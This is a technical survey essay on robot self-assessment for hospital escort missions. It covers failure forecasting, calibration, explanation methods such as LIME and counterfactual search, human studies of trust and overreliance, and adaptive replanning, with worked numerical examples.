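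*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* criticises assumption tracking because a sophisticated robot may rely on a huge number of assumptions, and checking them all could take more computing than the original task. It adds that designers can't predict which assumptions will matter, and that a broken one doesn't always lead to failure. The last objection applies mainly to systems that treat any violation as a failure. Cao and colleagues avoid it by estimating from past runs how much each pattern of violations delays the robot. The objection about effort is stronger. Cao and colleagues' first navigation robot needed about 1,100 lines of code to drive and more than 2,700 to assess itself. The team found that checks on the sensors alone kept most of the accuracy in that task, so a ward could begin with those and a few measures of progress. It could use the checks as simple warnings from the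 first day, but it could estimate a probability only after recording enough missions, including some that failed.

### Missions that fail silently

A robot can also complete every step of its plan without achieving what people wanted. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, call this a silent mission failure. Their drones follow plans that software generates from logical rules. The software guarantees that the drone will reach its goal if certain assumptions hold. If one fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the drone may still report that it has finished.

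One mission is an aerial search for a target. The plan treats a zone as searched once the drone has photographed it, which assumes that the photograph covers the whole zone. The monitor checks that the drone stays within 1 metre of the intended point and tilts by less than 3 degrees while the camera takes the picture. If the drone breaks either limit, the monitor records the violation, and the operator can find out after the flight that the drone has not really searched that zone.

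The team writes these checks in HLola, a language in which each output is a formula over streams of readings, such as the average of the last three altitudes. The language lets developers calculate in advance how much memory a monitor will need. A monitor that checked a real drone's recorded flights for entry into a no-fly zone used a constant 13.4 megabytes.

A second monitor forecasts violations during the flight. It simulates the drone's path in steps of 0.05 seconds, using the current wind and the drone's steering rules, and continually updates its estimate of how quickly the drone responds. It then predicts how far from the next target the drone will pass. In a simulated patrol with rising wind, the predicted error on one leg exceeded 100 metres, and the monitor triggered a search for a better path. The wind later became too strong, and the drone returned to its launch point.

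This forecast gives a distance, whereas Cao and colleagues give a probability. It needs no records of past failures, because the physics of flight determines how the wind affects the path. No comparable equation describes how a patient responds to an instruction, so forecasts of human behaviour on a ward would have to rely more on recorded missions.

A silent failure could occur on a ward if a visitor followed the robot to the analysis room while the patient stayed in the waiting room. A robot that tracks only the nearest person would record the escort as complete, and its forecast of a 95% chance of success would appear correct. The false success in the records would make later forecasts too optimistic. Scanning the patient's wristband on arrival would directly test the assumption that the person following the robot is the patient.

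### Robots run by learned policies

The robots in these studies have planners or controllers whose rules a designer can inspect. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a network has no list of assumptions to check and often makes no explicit prediction of how the task will go. Researchers therefore look for signs of failure in the network's internal activity, its proposed movements and the camera images.

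*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two warning signs and needs no examples of failure. The first is how far the activity in the network's last layer is from what is normal for its training data. The second comes from comparing the network's plans. It plans movements in short, overlapping batches, so two successive batches both include a plan for the same moment. If those plans keep conflicting, the robot is probably in trouble. This check adds little computing because the network has already produced both plans.

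*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a method intended to warn of a failure before it occurs and identify its type from a fixed list. The method learns from the internal activity of the robot's vision-language-action model during successful and failed attempts, using the time of each failure. Knowing the type helps in choosing a response, since a robot about to drop a tray needs different help from one reaching for the wrong tray.

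*ReAP* estimates the risk of the robot's next actions by predicting its failure detector's internal summary of the camera images after those actions. It has been tested with several kinds of policy, in simulation and on real robots.

*SAFE* (2025) addresses failure detection across many tasks, so developers would not have to build a new detector for each one. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) looks for failure signals in the course of the robot's attempts. *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds a supervisor that predicts and corrects failures.

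These monitors mostly cover a single task, such as picking up an object, and may warn only moments before the failure. A hospital mission lasts minutes and includes several such tasks. A ward could forecast the mission's outcome by combining the monitor's risk estimate with the time left and the patient's condition. For example, if the robot has a 10% chance of dropping the equipment and would need two minutes to recover, the forecast should depend on whether the mission has two minutes to spare.

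It is unclear whether anyone has tested these six monitors with people present. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* defines the problem using camera images, an instruction, the robot's actions and a list of failure types, but nothing that describes a person's condition or intentions. A patient would be represented only in the camera images. The network could carry out every movement normally and the mission could still fail because the patient had sat down. Before buying such a monitor, a hospital should ask for trials in which people reach into the robot's workspace, take things away and ignore its requests, as the person did with the blocks.

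## Explaining the forecast to the people concerned

A nurse who sees a 30% chance of success needs to know what is wrong before deciding what to do. The most accurate predictors in the hospital study can't show this directly, because each one combines too many decision trees for anyone to read. The Milan group therefore varies the predictor's inputs and observes how its output changes to work out which factors matter.

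### One patient or the average patient

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single forecast. It changes the factors of the current case at random to create many similar cases, runs the predictor on each, and gives the most weight to the cases closest to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the best simple model g as the one that minimises

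L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the predictor, π measures closeness to the current case, L is the error in g's approximation of f near that case, and Ω penalizes complexity, which keeps the list of factors short.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor forecasts these levels of fatigue:

| | Doctor walks fast | Doctor walks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly patient | 70% | 50% |
| Young patient | 40% | 20% |

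A weighted sum that starts at 20% and adds 30 points for an elderly patient and 20 for a fast doctor fits these four cases exactly. If the doctor's speed mattered only for elderly patients, both young patients would be at 20%. With all four cases counted equally, the best-fitting sum would then give the doctor's speed only 10 points, half its effect for elderly patients. Giving nearby cases more weight reduces this error but usually doesn't remove it.

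LIME gives the doctor a list with one weight per factor, so it can't show that some factors matter only under certain conditions. As an example of a useful explanation, Bersani and colleagues suggest that a fast doctor and a fast robot together may strongly affect fatigue only when the patient is unsteady.

A partial dependence plot shows how the predictor behaves on average. To plot the effect of the controller's fatigue limit, the software sets the limit to 60% in every case in the data, leaves the other factors alone and averages the predictions. It then does the same for 70%, 80% and so on. In symbols,

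f_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)]

where x_S is the factor in the plot, X_C stands for all the other factors, and E is the average over them.

Bersani and colleagues rank systems by six levels of explainability. A level 1 system explains nothing, and a level 2 system detects that somebody needs an explanation and collects data for it. Level 3 adds local explanations, such as LIME's, and level 4 adds global ones, such as partial dependence plots. Level 5 explanations are local and level 6 explanations are global, but both combine partial data from several people and machines. A higher level isn't always better for the reader. For example, a doctor with a patient waiting needs level 5, because level 6 averages over other patients.

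### The doctor's chart

In the group's example for the doctor, the predictor forecasts that the patient's fatigue will peak at 79%. LIME's chart shows the five most important factors. The patient's old age has the largest positive weight, +0.31, and a robot speed above 82.3 centimetres per second has the most negative, −0.29. If these weights are on the same scale as the forecast, as is normal in LIME, old age adds about 31 percentage points to it. The other three factors are the patient's walking speed, the doctor's walking speed and the doctor's starting position.

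The doctor can't change the patient's age, but can walk at a different speed and start from a different place. When the researchers changed those two factors, the forecast fell by 36 points to 43%, and both factors dropped out of the top five. This fall is much larger than the predictor's typical error of about 10 points. A predicted improvement still needs checking, because in the later framework described by Scandurra, formal verification confirmed an improvement in only 75% of the missions that the software had optimised.

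The chart also doesn't show that reducing the patient's fatigue could make the mission late. A slower doctor probably reduces fatigue by giving the patient a longer rest in the waiting room, which takes time. The doctor should therefore see the forecast for finishing on time next to the one for fatigue. The advice about the starting position is useful only for planning, before the mission begins.

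The researchers seem to have misread the chart. Their text gives the doctor's speed as 65.9 to 82.4 centimetres per second, but the chart gives that range for "p_speed", the patient's speed. It gives the doctor's speed, "d_speed", as 64.8 to 82.2. A busy doctor would be at least as likely to confuse the two labels, so a ward display should use full words.

The mission file names a TurtleBot3, which in one version of the scenario has a top speed of 26 centimetres per second, less than a third of the speed in the chart. The chart may therefore describe the predictor correctly and still attribute part of the forecast to a speed that this robot can't reach.

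### The administrator's plots

The administrator's plots show how the controller's settings affect the predicted chance of success. The chance rises almost linearly with maximum fatigue, and it is highest when minimum fatigue, the level at which a resting patient may walk again, is between 25% and 35%. The plot looks steep because its vertical axis runs only from about 0.26 to 0.33, and it would look almost flat on an axis from 0 to 1.

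The predicted probability of success is therefore about seven percentage points higher with the best settings than with the worst, but it is still only about 0.33. Because the group trained the predictor on pass-or-fail labels, this figure means that about a third of the combinations of factors would clear the chosen threshold, not that a third of missions would finish on time. With only 600 training cases, some of the seven-point difference may also be due to chance in which cases the team drew.

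An average can also hide opposite effects. If a higher fatigue limit added 20 points for half the patients and subtracted 6 for the other half, the plot would show the same gain of 7 points. Separate curves for young and elderly patients, or for healthy and unsteady ones, would show the administrator whether one setting suits everybody.

### Causes in the model and causes on the ward

Bersani and colleagues argue that the administrator can read the plots causally, because their model explicitly makes success depend on the factors. This is a fair argument within the model, because the software draws each factor at random and independently of the others, as in a randomised trial. No hidden third factor can therefore create a false link between the fatigue limit and success. The only remaining source of error is the predictor, which imitates the simulation imperfectly.

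The causal reading holds on the ward only to the extent that the model is accurate. In the model, for example, rest always reduces fatigue, though at varying rates. If real patients stiffen up after sitting down, extra rest stops could have a different effect from the one in the plot.

Training the predictor on real missions would make it more realistic but would weaken the causal argument. Suppose nurses accompany the patients who seem least likely to manage alone. The records will then link nurses with late missions. LIME may list "nurse present" as a reason for a poor forecast, and a doctor who mistook this for a cause would send the nurse away.

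Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, use a flagpole to illustrate the difference between predicting and explaining. The length of the pole's shadow and the angle of the sun are enough to calculate its height, but the shadow doesn't make the pole tall. They argue that a robot working among people should explain its actions by the causes, goals and rules that really produced them, and they reject approximations constructed afterwards. LIME produces approximations of this kind. Using it is more defensible for a forecast than for a robot's decision, because the staff mainly want to know what would change the outcome. The display should therefore distinguish factors that only help to predict trouble from those the staff can change to prevent it.

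### Predictors that people can read

The predictor itself can be simple enough to read. *Interpretable Run-Time Prediction and Planning in Co-Robotic Environments* uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict whether a robot will force an oncoming person to change course. The robot has a library of earlier encounters, each with eight measurements such as distance, heading and speed. It picks the encounters most like the current one and builds a small tree from them. The tests that lead to the prediction are also the explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent how the robot reached the prediction.

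In one example, the robot predicts interference because the person is less than 1.76 metres ahead, measured along its direction of travel, and the gap between them isn't growing by more than 0.24 metres per second. The branches that end in "not interfering" show what would reverse the prediction. Most of them depend on the person's movements, so the robot builds a second tree that varies only its own speed and lane. One option it gives is to slow from 0.6 to below 0.25 metres per second. The doctor's chart could also separate what the reader can control from what they can't.

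The robot chooses between the options by multiplying two measures of how unreliable each branch is. The printed formula for one of them gives the share of earlier cases that the branch gets right, but according to the description it should give the share that the branch gets wrong. Anyone rebuilding the monitor should follow the description.

In 50 simulated trials with ten people, the method eliminated interference 72% of the time, and each calculation took 30 to 90 milliseconds. The remaining cases arose in dense crowds. When the researchers removed much of the library for a laboratory run, the robot turned towards the person and came within 0.91 metres, inside the 1-metre limit. After it added this encounter to its library, it stayed at least 2.13 metres away. A readable rule can still be wrong, so a monitor should warn its users when the current case is unlike anything in its records.

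*Interpretable Run-Time Monitoring and Replanning for Safe Autonomous Systems Operations* (2020) uses decision trees to predict whether a drone is about to become unsafe. It presents them as addressing a weakness of reachability analysis, which can guarantee safety but doesn't explain why a situation is dangerous or how to correct it.

### The nearest success

People who ask why something failed often want to know what would have made it succeed. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, answer this for a robot that stacks one 5-centimetre cube on another. They simulated 20,000 drops with random positions, heights and colours, and a program used the results to learn a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached. Position and height affected success, but colour didn't. After a failure, the program searches for the attempt closest to the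 failed one that has a predicted chance of success above 80%.

For example, a cube dropped from 5 centimetres up and 1.5 centimetres off centre had a 58% chance of staying on. A slightly lower drop would have raised this to 91%, so the program explained that the robot had dropped the cube from too high. Moving the cube towards the centre would also have worked, and the program blamed the height only because its search found that change first. On a ward, the search should start with the changes that are easiest for staff to make.

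In 180 trials on each of two real robots, the observed success rates agreed about 70% with the model's predictions on the team's measure. They differed most for high drops, where the cubes fell off more often than predicted.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro also use random sampling to justify calling these factors causes, but their findings depend on the range they sample. In one experiment in their follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), they simulated mostly low drops, and the program no longer found any link between height and success. Similarly, a hospital that simulated only slow robots might conclude that speed doesn't matter.

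In the follow-up, the robot uses the network to predict failure before it lets go of the cube, and then moves the cube to the nearest position that should work. The team tested this in simulation, with one cube and with a tower of three on top of a base cube.

| | One cube | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that failed without corrections | 74% | 81% |
| Failures prevented by corrections | 97% | 75% |
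| Failures that the model did not predict | 1% | 0.4% |
| Successes that the model predicted as failures | 42% | 91% |

The three-cube model predicted failure in 98% of all cases, so its warnings carried almost no information. Yet the method can attach a specific reason to each warning, such as a cube being too far to the left, which can make a false alarm more convincing. An unnecessary correction does little harm for a robot arm, but on a hospital ward it may take a nurse away from another patient.

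The three-cube model traces delayed effects better. In real tests, a badly centred first cube stayed in place, but the tower fell after the second or third. A model of single drops can't connect that fall to the first cube. A long first escort could likewise leave a patient too tired for the last one, so a good explanation of a late mission may have to go back several services.

### Putting the reason into words

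The simplest way to turn a forecast into language is to fill in a template. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, uses three templates. They state which assumptions no longer hold, the current chance of success, and what that chance would be if one of those assumptions held again. In one simulated trial, a robot arranging blocks reported that its chance of success was 5%, but would be 75% if it could grip the blocks as they were set up. A few steps later it could grip them, and the forecast rose to about 75%.

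This agreement is encouraging, but it is a single example, and both figures came from the same predictor. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and knew what internal names such as "hasPossession" meant. They acknowledge that other people would need ordinary sentences, and suggest that language models could replace the templates.

*Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* is a thesis on robots for work such as underwater exploration and pipeline inspection. It compares templates and language models, and studies which styles of explanation users prefer and which best help them understand the robot's situation.

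A template can only repeat what the monitor calculated, so its explanations are dull but easy to check. A language model can adapt its wording to a doctor or a patient, but it may add a plausible reason that didn't come from the monitor. A cautious design would take every factor and number from the monitor, let the language model choose the wording, and check the finished sentence against the monitor's output.

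Language also lets people ask follow-up questions. Arnold and colleagues describe a bystander who tried to use a litter-patrol robot near Los Angeles to call the police during a fight. The robot's buttons didn't call them, and it continued its rounds. Someone who asks "Why won't you call the police?" wants to know why the robot didn't do what they expected, so a list of factors would be a poor answer. A useful answer would explain what the robot's job is and who can redirect it. A nurse might similarly ask why the robot is waiting instead of fetching help, and would need the answer while there is still time to act on it.

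### When people see a forecast

The best evidence on how people use forecasts comes from simple online tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 155 participants guided a simulated robot past hidden craters. They could drive it themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. Some saw a confidence grade based on the robot's simulations, and others saw a random one. Everyone also did some tasks without seeing a grade.

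The robot fell into a crater significantly less often when participants had simulation-based reports than when they had none. The effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.22, compared with 0.35 for having a robot that drove well. Participants with a report also abandoned more tasks, so part of the benefit may have come from giving up early. Giving up made sense under the rules, which deducted three points for an abandoned task and five for a crater, but on a hospital ward it would still leave a patient waiting. The analysis also treats 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did several, so the result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

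The robot's confidence reports did not significantly increase trust, but participants took over the driving more when reported confidence was low. They tended to do so whether or not the report was accurate.

In *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) also found, in an online navigation study, that a robot's reports of its confidence improved performance and helped people choose when to let it drive. Trust did increase in this study, which makes the effect on trust less consistent than the benefit to performance. The reports in these experiments stated only how confident the robot was, so the results support showing people a forecast but are not evidence for adding reasons to it.

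### When people see a reason

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested explanations of failures that had already happened, rather than predicted ones. They showed online participants a simulated robot that had stopped while moving objects in a kitchen. Participants had to identify the cause and choose a remedy, first for six failures without explanations and then for 12 more. In the second part, the type of explanation depended on the participant's group. The team excluded people who got everything right in the first part, which left 70 participants in five groups.

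One group of participants got no explanation. A second read only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find the object. Other groups also read what the robot had just completed, what in the surroundings had caused the problem (the object was hidden from view), or both. People who read about the surroundings were better at identifying the cause than those who got no explanation or read only which action had failed. Explanations that covered both the surroundings and the robot's recent actions worked best overall, especially for faults inside the robot that nobody could see.

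The evidence that explanations helped people choose the right remedy was weaker. Explanations that described the surroundings worked better than none, but it was not clear that they worked better than naming only the failed action. This matters on a ward, where knowing why the robot has stopped is useful mainly if it leads to the right response.

In a second study with 41 participants, a neural network explained failures in an office it had not seen in training. Its explanations helped people identify causes about as well as handwritten ones did. The improvement in identifying remedies, compared with no explanation, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the study could have missed a real difference between the network's explanations and the handwritten ones. The team also chose the network from ten trained versions because it did best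 on those same office scenes, so results on a ward would probably be somewhat worse.

A message for a nurse could follow the most successful pattern: "The robot has brought the equipment to the analysis room. It is now waiting because the patient has sat down again." This tells the nurse what is already done and where to go. Nobody has shown that the pattern works as well for a failure that is predicted but hasn't happened yet.

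### Better decisions and higher trust

Unlike trust, which is an attitude, reliance is something people do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect recommendations. It reports an experiment that measured how far errors planted in a language model's answers carried over into participants' own work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures how often people use an AI system's predictions and how willing they say they are to rely on it. Neither study involves robots, but a trial on a ward could use both approaches.

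Suppose a monitor's forecasts lead to the right decision in 80 missions out of 100. A nurse who always follows them makes 80 right decisions. A nurse who notices five of the 20 bad forecasts and follows all the other forecasts makes 85. If explanations help the nurse notice ten, the number rises to 90. But if the explanations are so persuasive that the nurse stops questioning the monitor, it drops back to 80, even though the nurse would report more trust in a questionnaire.

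*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that persuasive, natural-sounding text can strengthen people's tendency to defer to automation and to treat software as if it were a person. A robot that tells a nurse "I am worried about Mrs Rossi" could encourage both tendencies. It could instead say "The patient has rested twice as long as expected", which the nurse can check.

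The Milan group has so far judged its explanations itself, but plans to show them to the people they are meant for. In a good test, doctors and nurses would review recorded missions, some with forecasts that the researchers know to be wrong. One group would see no forecast, another only the probability, and a third the probability with its reasons. The researchers would then count correct decisions separately for right and wrong forecasts. If the reasons helped only when the forecast was right, they would make the monitor more persuasive without helping people catch its mistakes.

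## Checking the forecast, acting on it and repairing it

A forecast can be wrong even when its explanation is clear. To find out how good a monitor is, the hospital has to record each forecast and compare it with how the mission ended. The same records help the hospital decide which warnings to act on and when to repair the predictor.

### Counting alarms

Suppose 50 of a ward's 1,000 missions fail. A monitor catches 90% of these failures but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 950 missions. It warns correctly about 45 missions, misses five failures and raises 95 false alarms. A nurse who answers all 140 alarms will find a real problem only 32% of the time.

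The 32% depends on how often missions fail as well as on the monitor. If half the missions failed, the same monitor would raise 500 alarms and 450 of them would be correct. A supplier who tests a monitor on equal numbers of successes and failures can therefore honestly report that 90% of its alarms are correct, even though only 32% will be correct on the ward. On this ward, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms far more than catching every failure would. About 45 of 55 alarms would be correct, compared with 50 of 145.

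Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, measure it by sorting forecasts into ten equal ranges of probability and calculating

ECE = Σ αᵢ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ|

where αᵢ is the share of forecasts in range i, Aᵢ is their average and Bᵢ is the share of those cases that succeeded. ECE stands for expected calibration error. Suppose 60 missions had forecasts averaging 90% and 48 of them (80%) succeeded, while 40 had forecasts averaging 40% and 20 (50%) succeeded. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A low error isn't enough by itself. On the ward above, a monitor that forecast a 95% chance of success for every mission would have no calibration error and would never warn anybody. Cao and colleagues therefore report it together with the AUC,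 which measures how well forecasts separate successes from failures.

A correct warning can also come too late. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) defines forecasting time as the time between the prediction of a failure and the failure itself, and suggests measuring it at several levels of confidence. A monitor might put the chance of failure above 50% four minutes before the deadline and above 90% only one minute before. If a nurse needs two minutes to reach the patient, ward staff have to act at the 50% level and accept more false alarms.

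Norton and colleagues also describe a curve that plots a robot's success on the tasks it accepts against the share it declines. If the ward robot declined all 140 missions with an alarm, 855 of the remaining 860 would succeed, or 99.4%, but 95 of the declined missions would have succeeded too. Their other metrics include the gap between predicted and actual completion times, the number of human interventions and the frequency of replanning. They warn that experiments have not yet thoroughly validated some of these metrics.

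Interventions make false alarms harder to count. If a nurse responds to a warning and rescues the mission, the log shows a warning followed by a success, as it would for a false alarm. The monitor therefore looks less accurate when staff respond well. A hospital can avoid this by first running the monitor for some weeks without showing anyone its forecasts, while staff work as usual. Once staff can see the forecasts, the hospital should log every intervention with the warning that prompted it.

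The final test of a monitor is how many missions it helps to complete, and an accurate monitor can still do badly on it. *EmbodiedIntentBench* (Bhattacharjya, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared image-recognition settings for simulated drones that had to find and confirm targets. One setting recognised 87.5% of the visible targets when it could process every image, but it completed one of 16 missions, while a less accurate setting completed 14. During a mission, a drone misses new views while it is still processing an earlier image, so slow processing can leave it without the evidence it needs. The drones followed fixed, recorded paths, so the test covers computing choices but not navigation. The same problem could occur on a ward if a patient sat down before the monitor had finished an accurate forecast.

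### When to distrust a forecast

Overall error rates don't identify which of today's forecasts is wrong. For this, Cao and colleagues add a second predictor to the assumption tracking described earlier. The first predictor forecasts success or failure. The second estimates the probability that this forecast is correct, using four measurements:

- how much the current assumption checks differ from the most similar earlier cases
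- how confident the first forecast is
- how much of the predicted total time the robot has used
- how much of the task it has finished

The team tested this on the navigation and block-arranging tasks from its earlier work. The calibration errors were as follows.

| | Navigation | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| First predictor | 9.2% | 24.4% |
| First predictor with extra training data | 3.9% | 17.1% |
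| First predictor after Platt calibration | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Second predictor | 0.7% | 2.6% |

Platt calibration fits an S-shaped curve that converts each raw forecast into a corrected probability. It performed at least as well as the second predictor, so a hospital that only wants trustworthy probabilities can use this much simpler method.

The second predictor is more useful for picking out individual bad forecasts. It separated correct from incorrect forecasts with an AUC of 0.939 for navigation and 0.948 for the arm. These figures aren't comparable with the first predictor's 0.916 and 0.774, which measure how well it separated successful from failed runs, although Cao and colleagues present them as improvements. In navigation, giving the first predictor the extra data raised its AUC from 0.916 to 0.985. A ward with a few hundred new mission records should try that first.

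The forecast's confidence was a poor guide to its reliability. A second predictor that used only this confidence scored about 0.57 in both tasks, barely better than guessing, while one that used only the share of the task completed scored 0.69 and 0.75. An extreme percentage early in a mission may therefore be unreliable.

Cao and colleagues leave open how to combine the two predictors. If the first forecasts success and the second estimates a 30% chance that this forecast is correct, the mission will probably fail. An estimate of 50% is the least informative, because success and failure are then equally likely, so a ward display could show "no reliable forecast" instead of a number.

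### Unfamiliar situations

The learned digital twins of Isaku and colleagues, described earlier, flag a situation as unlike their training data when the reconstruction error exceeds its normal average by a set number of standard deviations, for example three. They mark each flag as "confident" or "uncertain". Isaku and colleagues suggest that the robot could change its behaviour immediately after a confident flag, while a person could review an uncertain one.

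Their results show a danger in this rule, which would allow the most automatic action where the twin's forecasts least justify it. For the ferry, nearly all the flags were uncertain, so a person would review them. For the office robot, every flag was confident, so the robot would respond automatically each time, even though its twin may be overconfident. A hospital should check that "confident" flags are right more often than uncertain ones before it lets them trigger anything.

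The team compared the twin with a simpler check that measures the error between predicted and actual movement. For the office robot, both ranked unfamiliar situations above normal ones equally well, with an AUC of 0.97 each. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the disturbances, the twin raised false alarms in 5.6% of normal cases and the simpler check in 12%. The simpler check also works only after the movement has happened.

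Even a strict limit produces false flags if the monitor checks often enough. If normal errors followed a bell curve, about one reading in 740 would exceed the average by more than three standard deviations. With one independent reading per second, a 400-second mission would then have a 42% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring several flags in a row would remove most of these but delay detection by a few seconds.

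### Testing the model against events

Even in a familiar situation, the model can be wrong about what usually happens next. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that continually tests whether a probabilistic model matches the running system. At each step, the monitor uses the model to predict the next state, observes what happens and scores the prediction.

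One suitable score is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives a walking patient a 90% chance of still walking at the next reading and a 10% chance of having stopped. If the patient walks on, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the patient stops, it is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Lower scores are better, and if the model is right they average

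0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18

If the patient really stops 30% of the time, the average rises to 0.50, which is what a model would score if it always gave both outcomes a 50% chance.

The monitor reports the average with a margin of error that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of holding at every step at once. Staff can therefore check it as often as they like without weakening the guarantee, but the guarantee makes the margin wide at first. By the paper's formula, the monitor would need about 200 readings to establish that this patient's score was above 0.18. That is too many to help during one short escort, but the monitor could show within a day or two that the model doesn't suit the ward's patients.

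Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on eight standard Markov chains, using deliberately damaged copies as the models. When they inverted the probabilities, so that likely changes became unlikely, the monitor distinguished the damaged model from the true one after 29 to 52 observations on average. When they added a little random noise instead, it needed 71 to 105 observations for five of the chains and had not distinguished the two models after 1,000 for the other three. Each update took about 0.2 milliseconds. A hospital has no true model, but it can compare its model with a cruder one, such as the coin toss.

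An average can hide errors about rare events. A model that leaves out fainting will still score well, because patients hardly ever faint. Henzinger and colleagues offer a weighted version that lets the user give some states and changes more weight, so a ward could weight fainting heavily. The method also assumes that the monitor can fully observe the system's state. The monitor can detect whether a patient is walking or standing, but it can only estimate fatigue.

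### Choosing a response

Once a warning seems credible, somebody or something has to respond to it. The cost of a false alarm differs greatly between responses.

| Response | When it could help | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inform a person | Someone nearby can fix the cause | A wasted trip |
| Slow down | The patient can't keep up | Lost time |
| Replan | Another route or order avoids the problem | Computing time and a plan the staff didn't expect |
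| Change the level of autonomy | A person can judge the situation better than the robot | An operator's attention |
| Stop | Continuing would make matters worse | The mission itself |

A ward could decide whether to answer an alarm by comparing the time a nurse's trip takes with the time it is likely to save. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trip takes five minutes, a failed mission wastes 40 minutes of staff time, and the nurse can rescue half of the missions that would otherwise fail. A trip saves 20 minutes on average when the alarm is right, so it is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 5/20, or 25%. The alarms in the first example are right 32% of the time, so answering all 140 would take 700 minutes and save 900.

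On the same ward, stopping the robot at every alarm would end 95 missions that were going to succeed, raising the number of failures from 50 to 145. This objection doesn't apply to stops that prevent injuries, which shouldn't depend on a mission forecast.

Slowing down can cause the failure that the monitor predicted. A 30-metre escort takes 115 seconds at 0.26 metres per second and 150 seconds at 0.20 metres per second. The extra 35 seconds may use up all the time the mission had to spare. The monitor should therefore forecast the outcome at the lower speed before the robot slows down.

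Replanning changes the order of tasks, the route or who does what. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) first uses a numerical planner for the parts that don't involve chance, then uses probabilistic model checking to handle the uncertain parts and verify the plan. This produced plans for problems that were too large for a single model of the whole problem. After a change, the method can sometimes adapt the existing plan, which takes less computing than starting again. It doesn't yet handle several changes at once or account for human fatigue, so it couldn't replan for a tired patient and a weak battery together.

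A change in a robot's level of autonomy transfers some decisions between the robot and a person. Norton and colleagues propose counting how often each of them starts these changes. In safety-critical work, a high proportion started by people suggests poor performance. On a hospital ward, it could mean that nurses keep noticing trouble before the monitor detects it, and those cases belong in the monitor's record as missed failures or late warnings.

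### AdaptEASE: new settings during the mission

AdaptEASE, a framework from Scandurra and the Milan researchers, can adjust a robot's settings automatically. Like the group's earlier design, it uses surrogate predictors, trained before the mission, to forecast the outcome and explain it. If the forecast is poor, it searches for new settings that balance the robot's performance against people's comfort. The robot can adopt them without waiting for the slower formal verification, which runs separately and gives people an assessment of the decision.

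*Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for the same hospital mission. It uses an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II to look for settings that give a high probability of success and low fatigue. The algorithm starts with many combinations of settings, keeps the best, mixes and alters them, and repeats. It ends with a set of combinations in which no option beats another on both goals. For example, 92% success with fatigue of 0.55 and 88% success with fatigue of 0.35 could both stay in the set, but 85% with 0.50 would drop out because the second option is better on both. Choosing between the first two means deciding how much extra fatigue is acceptable for four more percentage points of success, and a hospital should make that decision openly before the software selects an option.

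The search can change the robot's speed and the controller's limits on distance and fatigue. Benecchi and colleagues also list the walking speeds of the patient and the doctor as controllable, but a patient may not walk at the planned speed, and the plan may then not bring the predicted benefit.

In the test of AdaptEASE, the predictors estimated a statistically significant improvement across 1,000 optimised mission configurations. The slower verification confirmed better performance for 75% of them. The other 250 may include configurations that got worse, stayed about the same, or improved too little for the verification to detect. With a simulation error of up to 0.05 either way, for example, a real rise from 0.80 to 0.86 gives the overlapping ranges 0.75–0.85 and 0.81–0.91.

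Searching also makes the chosen setting look better than it is, because the search favours settings whose benefits the predictor overestimates. Suppose 100 settings are equally good and the predictor's errors are random, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The setting with the best forecast will then look about 12 points better than it is. The predictor tends to make similar errors on similar settings, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

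The main concern for the ward is that the robot may already have changed its behaviour when verification fails to confirm the improvement. This is acceptable for a small change in following distance, but a change that could exhaust a patient should wait for verification or a nurse's approval. The 75% figure refers to performance, so it doesn't measure how often patients were more comfortable.

### Repairing the predictor

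Benecchi and colleagues use these failed changes to improve the surrogate predictor. Whenever the planner selects new settings, their software checks them against the reference model, a slower and more detailed model of the mission. If the surrogate predicted that the settings would meet the requirement but the reference model predicts that they won't, the software creates new training cases close to the error. The reference model labels these cases, and the software trains the surrogate on the old and new cases together. This happens in the background while the robot keeps using the existing surrogate.

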